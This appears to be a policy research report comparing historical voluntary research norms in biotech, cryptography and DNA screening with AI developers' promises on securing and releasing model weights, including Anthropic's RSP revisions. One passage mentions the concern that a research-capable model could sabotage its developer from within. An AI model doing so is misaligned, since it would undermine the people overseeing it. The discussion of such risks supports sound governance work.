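Some researchers broke the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and lost federal grants as a result.

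NIH could not enforce its guidelines on private companies by withdrawing funding, because they had received none. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in the late 1970s to extend the rules to everyone, but none passed. Companies generally said they would follow the guidelines anyway, though drug manufacturers objected to a ten-litre limit on cultures and to disclosing trade secrets. Eli Lilly and Genentech applied to NIH before growing their bacteria in larger volumes, and from 1980 NIH ran a formal scheme for companies that wanted its approval. Companies had some reason to comply, since an accident could have brought lawsuits and revived the bills, and a few towns, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, had made the guidelines compulsory. But most of the evidence of compliance comes from companies that volunteered it, since no federal inspector visited the rest.

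The NIH guidelines could put researchers who had to follow them at a disadvantage. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert travelled to Porton Down, a British military research site, to work on the human insulin gene under the strictest containment. Genentech and its partners built the gene chemically, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and they produced human insulin first. NIH relaxed most of its restrictions over the next few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

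### Sending cryptography papers to an intelligence agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In the mid-1970s, university researchers ended its near-monopoly on the mathematics of codes. In 1977, an NSA employee wrote to a professional engineering society, warning that papers at an upcoming conference might break arms export law. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency was behind the letter, and the conference went ahead. The Patent Office then ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, not to disclose an encryption device he had tried to patent, and threatened him with two years in prison if he did. It withdrew the order after public protests.

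Inman first tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research. An internal NSA history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, then set up a study group of nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no access to secret material and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 they recommended a trial of voluntary review.

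*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a voluntary system for reviewing cryptography papers before publication. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the result. Davida, the study group's only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would be the first step towards a compulsory one.

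Accounts conflict on how many researchers cooperated. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and had found security problems in only two, both of which the parties resolved. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a sizable share. But Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, quotes a book on the NSA, according to which researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. The accounts may differ partly because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was already sending the NSA all its results on cryptography, and could account for many of the papers while researchers elsewhere sent few.

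By 1989, submitting cryptography papers to the NSA for review seems to have been fairly common. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that many universities and corporate research departments cooperated, though not all mathematicians did. The NSA said it approved about 93% of what it received. For most authors, then, compliance meant mailing an extra copy, and the norm was really tested only by the roughly 7% of papers that the NSA did not approve.

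Voluntary restraint did not always keep cryptography research private. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, had written a paper on fast, cheap encryption, and Xerox officials said the NSA had asked them not to publish it. (The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper.) Xerox held it back, but Merkle had already shown it to colleagues for comment. One of them passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. Gilmore wrote at the time that the bureaucracy had "no *legal* power to restrict us". He faced no charges, and Xerox did not sue him. Xerox had followed the voluntary norm, but one reviewer who disagreed with it was enough to make the paper public.

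The review system lasted about ten years. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. The scheme had suited a field of a few dozen people, most of whom worked with one another, and it was much harder to maintain once banks and software companies needed encryption and hired people to develop it. Pierce mentions two American wartime precedents. In the First World War, voluntary press censorship largely failed because publications that had not joined printed the information. In the Second World War, the government listed a narrow set of military facts that would help the enemy, and the press generally complied. Researchers outside the cryptographers' scheme could likewise publish what it was meant to withhold, and its scope was broad because the NSA decided which areas of research it covered.

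The NSA also influenced the field by reviewing applications to the National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research, and by persuading IBM to accept a shorter key, and so weaker protection, in the encryption standard that banks came to use. But Ron Rivest described one project in such general terms that the NSA let it pass, and he used the grant to help develop RSA, which later protected much of the internet's traffic.

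Inman later doubted that he had been protecting the right thing. Foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it had predicted. Meanwhile, weak commercial security let spies steal valuable secrets, including parts of the design of the F-35 fighter. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he had to decide again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. Supporters of open weights make much the same argument about making models available to defenders.

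### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies that build it chemically. In 2002 scientists made working poliovirus this way from its published sequence. Around that time, a few manufacturers began checking orders against lists of dangerous pathogens. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how this screening became an industry norm.

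Seven companies formed a first consortium in 2006 to prevent misuse and to influence regulation before an incident provoked a bad law. They already had an example of a bad law in a 2004 smallpox statute, which carried prison terms of 25 years to life and defined the virus so broadly that a manufacturer might have violated the statute by filling an order for vaccine research. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

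A second group, founded by German companies, drafted a code under which human experts would examine any worrying match. Experts were expensive and the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a preselected, continually updated list of worrying sequences. Critics attacked the proposal, which looked like the start of a race to the bottom, as less effective than what many companies already did, and its sponsors dropped it within months. That November both companies joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to a common protocol for screening customers and the sequences they order, and have since revised it, including in 2017.

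The protocol's reach is wide but incomplete. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. BGI, a large Chinese provider, has joined the consortium, although China has no national guidance on screening. Published tests have found that some providers do not screen reliably. Jason Gammack, who runs a company that makes DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the business.

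The US government followed the industry's lead. The health department published voluntary guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023. The guidance now also recommends that makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory, check both sequences and customers, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from the department's preparedness office (ASPR). In April 2024 the White House science office (OSTP) went further with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers on federal grants would have to buy only from providers that followed the framework. This gave the government a lot of leverage because federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, according to estimates cited in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

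President Trump withdrew the executive order behind the framework, and in May 2025 he ordered a replacement with stronger enforcement. It appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the terms. Anyone spending federal life-science money must buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use NIST-tested software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA). Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

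In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended tying research money to compliant suppliers. The policy that does this, with real checks, takes full effect in October 2027, nearly 21 years later. The industry's own protocol was in place for most of that time, and without it there would have been little screening for the policy to build on.

The rules still don't cover private buyers, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure that NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use.

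The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a U.S. Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, that would direct the commerce secretary to require screening by all gene synthesis providers. The House has a similar bill, and the European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Many DNA manufacturers want such laws, because they already pay for screening and their less careful competitors do not.

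The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also want mandatory screening for nucleic acid synthesis. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a letter they signed, which its publisher, the American think tank FAI, helped organise. Their support is sensible, since a model's advice on pathogens is less dangerous if nobody can order the materials, but it is also easier for a company to favour strict rules on someone else's product than on its own.

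### The breach of the genome editing statement

By 2015 a technique called CRISPR had made it fairly easy to alter genes, including in human embryos, where a change passes to later generations. In December of that year the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. The organising committee, chaired by David Baltimore, who had also helped organise Asilomar, concluded that research on embryos could continue but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited one until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee did not say who would decide when these conditions had been met.

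In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators found that he had raised his own money, evaded supervision and used a forged ethics approval. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none warned the public beforehand.

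The academies could condemn He but not punish him. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and that December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally, which was a crime regardless of the summit. Chinese guidelines from 2003 had already prohibited what He did, but they carried no criminal penalty. China has since made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos.

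The statement may still have helped indirectly. It gave scientists in many countries an agreed standard for condemning He within days, which made it harder for anyone to present him as a pioneer. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, also announced plans to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and there is no public record that he went ahead. Here too the obstacle was a government. A few months after He's announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, evidently thought the scientists' own statement was not enough, and asked governments to commit publicly to a moratorium.

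### How far the cases match model weights

DNA screening is the most developed of these norms, but its usefulness as a model for AI weights is limited. A DNA manufacturer decides on each order separately. If it makes a mistake, one customer gets one piece of DNA and still needs the skill to use it, and the manufacturer can refuse the next order. Publishing weights is a single decision that makes them available to every future user, including those no supplier would have approved. Partial adoption of a norm therefore offers less protection for weights. When nine out of ten DNA manufacturers screen orders, a criminal has to find the tenth, whereas one AI developer can supply everyone with a dangerous model even if the other nine withhold it.

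Screening suits access to closed models much better. A developer that sells access through an API can verify customers, investigate suspicious requests and close accounts, much as a DNA company does. A norm for API access to a model's riskiest biological abilities could reasonably borrow DNA companies' customer checks and eight-year records. It could apply the same measures to approved researchers who want a copy of the weights, although the developer can refuse only the initial request. Once researchers have the file, the developer cannot control whether they share it, just as Xerox could not control what Merkle's reviewers did with his paper.

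Cryptography papers are the closest match to model weights, because both can spread without limit. Wallerstein doubted that the NSA's arrangement would transfer easily to other fields. He thought it worked because the field was tiny, the agency understood the subject and used it daily, and troublesome papers were rare. Frontier AI meets the first condition, with few developers and few major releases a year. Government evaluators such as CAISI and AISI partly meet the second. The third is more doubtful, because each new model near the frontier is likely to raise the same questions about hacking and biology.

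Reviewing model weights also leaves less room for compromise than reviewing cryptography papers did. The NSA could ask an author to drop a paragraph and let the rest of the paper appear. Developers have no dependable way to remove one dangerous skill from finished weights, so a reviewer who finds a serious problem mostly has to ask for delay or for no release at all. Companies would refuse that much larger request more often than cryptographers refused the NSA. The NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published before the agency could review it, because authors sent their work to journals and to the agency simultaneously. A norm on weights should call for review to finish before release, as staged release allows.

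The biggest difference is who funds the work. NIH could enforce Asilomar's recommendations because university biologists could not work without grants. Frontier developers pay for their own training runs, and no research agency could replace or withhold the billions of dollars they spend. They are more like the biotechnology companies of the late 1970s, which mostly appear to have cooperated when a law seemed possible and the rules did not delay their products much. A rule against publishing weights can do far more harm than such delays to a company whose whole strategy is open release. He Jiankui's case is a warning about the opposite extreme, a small actor with private money who cares little about his colleagues' opinion. Someone like that could not afford to train a frontier model but could afford to fine-tune a published one.

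Asilomar's approach to uncertainty does carry over to model weights. The biologists started with strict precautions and loosened them as evidence accumulated, which they could do because a postponed experiment can be run later. A developer can likewise publish withheld weights later, but it cannot tighten the terms of a release that has already happened. This favours caution in doubtful cases, provided someone keeps checking whether the caution is still justified. Withholding also has drawbacks, as Inman came to think about encryption, and the companies that would benefit from weaker competition are not the best judges of when to stop withholding.

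## What AI companies promised about weights and what they did

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which concerned model weights. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Other governments have since produced their own texts, and a dozen developers have published safety frameworks. The promises on weights grew more precise for about two years, but developers then weakened some of the most demanding ones or made them conditional on what their rivals do. It is harder to establish whether companies kept their promises, because nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

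### What companies promised governments

The September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* tells companies to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. Companies should limit access to people whose jobs require it, establish a "robust insider threat detection program", and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

An auditor could check the limit on access, at least roughly, but the rest is vague. The insider programme has to match the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that was careless with those could be equally careless with its weights and still keep the promise.

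The scope was also narrow. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best, so a developer slightly behind the leader could argue that its models were exempt. In September the White House changed the threshold to the company's own best model. Both versions cover only unreleased weights, and neither offers guidance on when to release them.

The G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It contains 11 commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies have not signed the code, although they signed the White House commitments. The code's sixth commitment, on security, adds physical security to the measures the White House had listed, and mentions algorithms, servers and datasets alongside weights. It is no clearer than the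 White House text about how much protection is enough.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would define thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them, including with robust security controls for unreleased weights. A company that could not keep the risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model. The earlier government texts had not tied protection to danger in this way. But each company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own controls, so it can move a threshold to avoid breaking the promise.

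### The companies' own frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the most useful comparison of the frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found 12 published frameworks by December 2025. All but the one from Naver, a South Korean company, covered weight security. The table gives the main promise in nine of the other 11.

| Developer | What its framework promised on weights, as of December 2025 |
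|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong protection against most attempts by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, and by states using untargeted methods |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels, modelled on RAND's, from SL2 to SL4 depending on the model's capabilities |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | At its top level, security that withstands determined attempts supported by a state |
| Magic (United States) | Controls that make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and eventually for states |
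| Microsoft | For high-risk models, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| xAI | Protection, already in place, against a motivated attacker who is not a state |
| OpenAI | Six kinds of security practice for high-capability models, including access management and auditing |
| Amazon | Existing cloud security, such as encryption and hardware keys for staff |
| Meta | For the most dangerous models, access for a few experts and whatever protection is feasible |

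The first six rows are a clear improvement on "appropriately secure" because they specify the attacker. RAND deserves much of the credit. Google DeepMind uses its framework directly, and Magic based its measures on RAND's report. An outsider can now object that Google DeepMind recommends only SL2 for a model that could significantly help with biological weapons. That objection would have been difficult to make when every company promised to be robust.

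A company can describe its controls precisely without promising a precise level of security. Amazon names the encryption standard it uses, but readers can't tell from the passages METR quotes which attackers it expects to stop. Meta promises to prevent theft of its most dangerous models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets it decide that a safeguard is too expensive. Microsoft says its most dangerous models will probably need protections such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth, and acknowledges that the methods still need work.

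The frameworks contain even less about sharing. Meta's is the most informative, since it restricts a high-risk model to a core research team, which rules out publishing the weights. For moderate-risk models, Meta writes only that security will depend on how it plans to release them.

Nineteen months after the Seoul summit, some companies that had promised frameworks there had not published any. Six of the 16 original signatories were missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu. At least four of these six publish weights, and nobody can reverse such a release.

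### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out whether companies kept their commitments to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on each one. A company received a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two team members independently scored every item. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

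The average overall score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored much higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments.

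Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%. The three indicators were whether a company described its cybersecurity practices for weights, had an insider threat detection programme, and limited access to relevant staff. Eleven companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider threat detection programme. OpenAI and Microsoft described a secure research environment and a system for controlling access.

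The 17% average for weight security makes the leading developers look worse than they were. Several of the 11 companies that scored zero hardly develop models of their own, and Wang and colleagues doubt that the commitment made sense for such companies. On watermarking, companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks, which helped to raise that average to 92%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum together scored eight of a possible 18 points on weight security, or 44%, which is still poor for a promise they made voluntarily.

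More importantly, the score measures what companies disclose about their security. A company with excellent security gets zero if it publishes nothing about it, while one that describes a weak programme can get a point. The companies had promised the White House that they would report on their models' capabilities and limits, but they had not otherwise promised to publish evidence. A zero for weight security therefore means that outsiders could not tell from a company's documents whether it had kept its promise, not that it had broken it.

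Companies have a legitimate reason for this secrecy, since a detailed account of which systems hold the weights and which software monitors them would help a thief plan. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of the company's safety goals, omits some material partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All full-time Anthropic employees can read the full version.

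Secrecy does not explain the zeros very well. At least one company met each of the three indicators without apparent harm, so others could presumably have disclosed as much. Companies could publish facts that help an attacker little, such as that they have an insider programme or that 60 people can open the weights file. They could show only auditors the facts that would help an attacker a lot, such as the name of the monitoring software and the hours when nobody is on duty. A company may also stay silent because it has little to report, and outsiders can't distinguish that motive from caution.

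### Outside ratings and self-reports

Earlier checks on the White House commitments had found similar problems. A year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman concluded in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies technically met most of the commitments but often implemented them weakly. For example, companies had promised to reward people who report flaws in their AI systems, but the wording was loose enough that Google, Microsoft and Meta could exclude important safety problems from their rewards. None of Stein-Perlman's examples concerned weights, probably because he could read the rules of a reward scheme but couldn't inspect a company's servers.

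Broader ratings of AI companies don't show how well they protect their weights. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded eight developers in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The index covers six areas, including safety frameworks and governance, but weight security is not one of them, so a company could improve its grade considerably without making its weights any harder to steal.

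The G7 code has its own reporting scheme, run by the OECD. Developers answer a common questionnaire that covers information security, among other topics, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first reports appeared in April 2025, from roughly 20 organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A common questionnaire makes omissions easier to notice. Wang and colleagues had recommended a similar standard report, in which each company matches its actions to its commitments. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and a company that says it uses strict access controls has disclosed about as much as it would on its own website. Judging by how hospitals and defence contractors reported on themselves, such answers are weak evidence of what a company does.

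### Anthropic narrows its security standard

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer revising its promises, partly because it publishes a log of every change. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any government had asked for such a framework. Its February 2026 announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the original principle as if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft of the weights. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, ASL-2 security was meant to stop opportunistic thieves and ASL-3 security was meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

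In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its list of required ASL-3 measures with a description of the result they should achieve. It published the details on a separate page, where it still describes them as non-binding plans (Anthropic, 2026). The plans include requiring several people to approve access to the weights, making that access expire, planting fake weights to attract and expose intruders, and sweeping offices for listening devices. They are more specific than anything in the White House text. As in the Tallinn Manual, the rule itself is worded generally, and most of the practical content is somewhere easier to change.

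Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025. The policy had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers the standard had to guard against. The new version excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it announced its new model Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections.

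The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. ASL-3 was designed partly for models that could help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thought this danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen if someone found a prompt that defeated the safeguards than if someone stole the weights. Relatively few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. ASL-3 also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. With these models, Anthropic was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

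Critics objected to both arguments. A thief might steal a model for its commercial value and then pass it on, giving many people access to it without safeguards. LLaMA spread in roughly this way, through someone Meta had presumably trusted. A stolen model that could do research would also speed up whichever developer received it. And a company that does not defend against insiders is less protected against outsiders too, since criminals often hijack an employee's account and gain that employee's access.

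The critics have the stronger argument, at least on theft by criminals. Anthropic's reasoning about biological weapons is plausible for the most common kind of misuse, but it rests on the assumption that a theft leaves one thief with one copy. The revision also moved ASL-3 away from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

Critics inferred from the timing that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard and had changed it to avoid breaking it. There are more innocent explanations. For instance, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too disruptive to keep. It has not published enough for outsiders to tell. Anthropic did accept some burdens at the time. It activated ASL-3 before it had established that Claude Opus 4 needed it, and Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the measures included limits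 on outgoing network traffic, to prevent anyone from copying all the weights. RAND asks for the same kind of limit at SL3.

Anthropic had also said in 2023 that it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 came out contained no such definition. Anthropic's change log shows it had dropped a closely related commitment in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. That may be true, but the original promise was useful because it required the company to decide how much security the next generation of models would need before it had one to sell.

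### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its old policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the policy now lists security at RAND's SL4 among its recommendations for the industry and no longer includes the pause commitment. It also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

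In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams or double the pace of AI progress. The table below compares the recommendations with Anthropic's own plans.

| Capability | What the whole industry should do | What Anthropic plans to do itself |
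|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Guard against opportunistic theft | Keep ASL-3 protections or better |
| Replacing rare experts in designing new weapons | Security roughly at SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Automating top-level AI research | Security roughly at SL4, plus limits on what even the chief executive can do | Research projects on security against the best-equipped attackers, and logs of all critical development work |

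For the models that most need protection from states, Anthropic promises to research the problem and monitor its own systems closely, but it does not promise to reach a particular level of security.

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, Holden Karnofsky added that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily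 have got the impression that the policy bound the company.

The new policy asks a developer to make a strong argument that its models are safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that "They decide what is a good argument." He thought almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained.

Anthropic's argument has some force for weight security, but only while a rival has an equally capable model that is easy to steal, because guarding one model then does little to protect the public. When Anthropic has the strongest model, its security matters most, and it cannot blame the collective action problem for a theft from its own servers. The policy partly covers this case. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk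 is contained.

The rewrite also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's promise in the Seoul commitments not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. However, the promise required little, because the Seoul text allows a company to redefine its thresholds and what follows from crossing them, as Anthropic has done.

In place of the dropped commitments, Anthropic offers more information. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must describe its security measures, how well they work and any important changes. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. Roughly once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own main procedures, but not whether its security is good enough. Anthropic must also get an outside review of the risk report if the report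 covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

This has already proved useful, since journalists could quote the August 2026 report's admissions about Anthropic's security back at the company. The new policy requires less of Anthropic than the old one did, but it makes the company's shortfalls easier to see. Under the old policy, as the May 2025 dispute showed, outsiders were told too little to judge whether Anthropic had met its obligations. For a norm that nobody enforces, this may be a reasonable trade, provided that someone with influence over the company reads the reports.

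The safety roadmap works similarly. Anthropic describes its goals there as public targets that it will grade itself on, and says it will try not to weaken them just because it cannot meet them. In April 2026 it reported that it had started two ambitious research projects, and it replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals for the work. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that it also met a goal for testing its safeguards against misuse in October, almost three months early. Starting a project is an easy goal, and there is no comparable public record yet of a hard security goal met on time.

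### Promises that depend on rivals

Other developers had introduced similar conditions before Anthropic did. METR quotes Google DeepMind as recommending SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of its AI research teams, but saying that the field as a whole "must" take this on. Google DeepMind does not commit to reaching SL4 alone. In the critical newsletter *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, Savine dates Google DeepMind's shift to February 2025 and says it made any pause conditional on the rest of the industry. Savine argues that by February 2026 every other major developer had already adopted the reasoning that Anthropic then used.

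OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, which lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that it was not significantly adding to the overall danger. These conditions are better than nothing, especially the announcement, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

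But Anthropic's policy also says that if the company has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models can show that the risks are contained, it will match or exceed their efforts, and delay its own models until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay its models.

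The upward clauses could in principle help the industry settle on a higher standard, but they will seldom apply to weight security. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply, and its competitors disclose no more about their servers than the companies that Wang and colleagues scored at zero. A rival's careless release, by contrast, is public within hours. The conditions for relaxing safeguards are therefore much easier to observe than the conditions for strengthening them, so promises like these will tend to weaken unless companies can verify one another's security.

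A company could make such clauses fairer by requiring, before it weakens its security because of a rival, the same "strong evidence" that Anthropic requires before strengthening its own. Currently, a developer that suspects its competitors of neglecting security has an excuse to neglect its own, and its suspicion is hard to disprove.

### Chinese developers

No Chinese company signed the White House commitments, but Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, signed the Seoul summit commitments. METR's comparison did not list it among the companies with published frameworks. In November 2026, two and a half years after the summit, Z.ai published a framework for open-weight models that it had written with Concordia AI. The framework gives general advice to developers, and Z.ai has not committed to applying the framework's three zones to its own next model. The framework therefore fulfils only part of what Z.ai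 promised in Seoul.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models, protect data, secure the systems they build on and be more transparent. Western commitments cover similar topics, which suggests that companies can share a norm across a political divide without signing the same documents. There is less evidence that the Chinese companies followed through. In the AI Safety Index of December 2025, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba's cloud division a D−. The American companies Meta and xAI also received a D.

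Promises to secure weights matter less for these companies because many of them publish the weights of their best models. Security then protects a model only between training and release, which is still useful if the developer wants time to test it or give defenders a head start. A promise about when to withhold a model would matter more, but both Chinese and Western commitments are vaguest on that subject. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is better evidence than its signature in Seoul that it takes the question seriously.

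### What the promises changed

The documents clearly exist because of the norms. METR found only three frameworks to compare in August 2024 and 12 by December 2025. The Seoul signatories had agreed to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their first frameworks in the two weeks before it ended, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic's policy came earlier, but METR had suggested the idea before Anthropic adopted it, so in that case too the norm came from outside government.

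It is much less certain that the promises made weights safer. Leading developers would probably have adopted roughly SL1 or SL2 security anyway to protect their trade secrets. Wang and colleagues think future commitments should require companies to report what they changed because of the commitments. No such reports exist for the 2023 promises, and without a record of each company's security before it signed, nobody can now work out what the promises changed.

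ASL-3 is the most likely exception. Anthropic had said in advance that a sufficiently dangerous model would require better security, and it put new measures in place when it could not rule out that it had built one. It believes that its policy made teams do difficult work that would otherwise have lost out to commercial priorities. Companies tend to judge their own policies generously, and Anthropic also had trade secrets to protect. But commercial motives alone do not explain why it tied the measures to a model's usefulness for making weapons, which has little to do with the model's value to a competitor.

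The companies did not keep to the written standard once it became burdensome. Anthropic removed insiders with access to the weights from the threats ASL-3 had to cover shortly before applying it, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind left SL4 to the industry as a whole. This is what one would expect if companies follow a norm only while the benefit to them outweighs the burden. According to the people who spoke to the Financial Times, OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below SL3 by December 2026, which is close to the level they might have reached out of ordinary self-interest.

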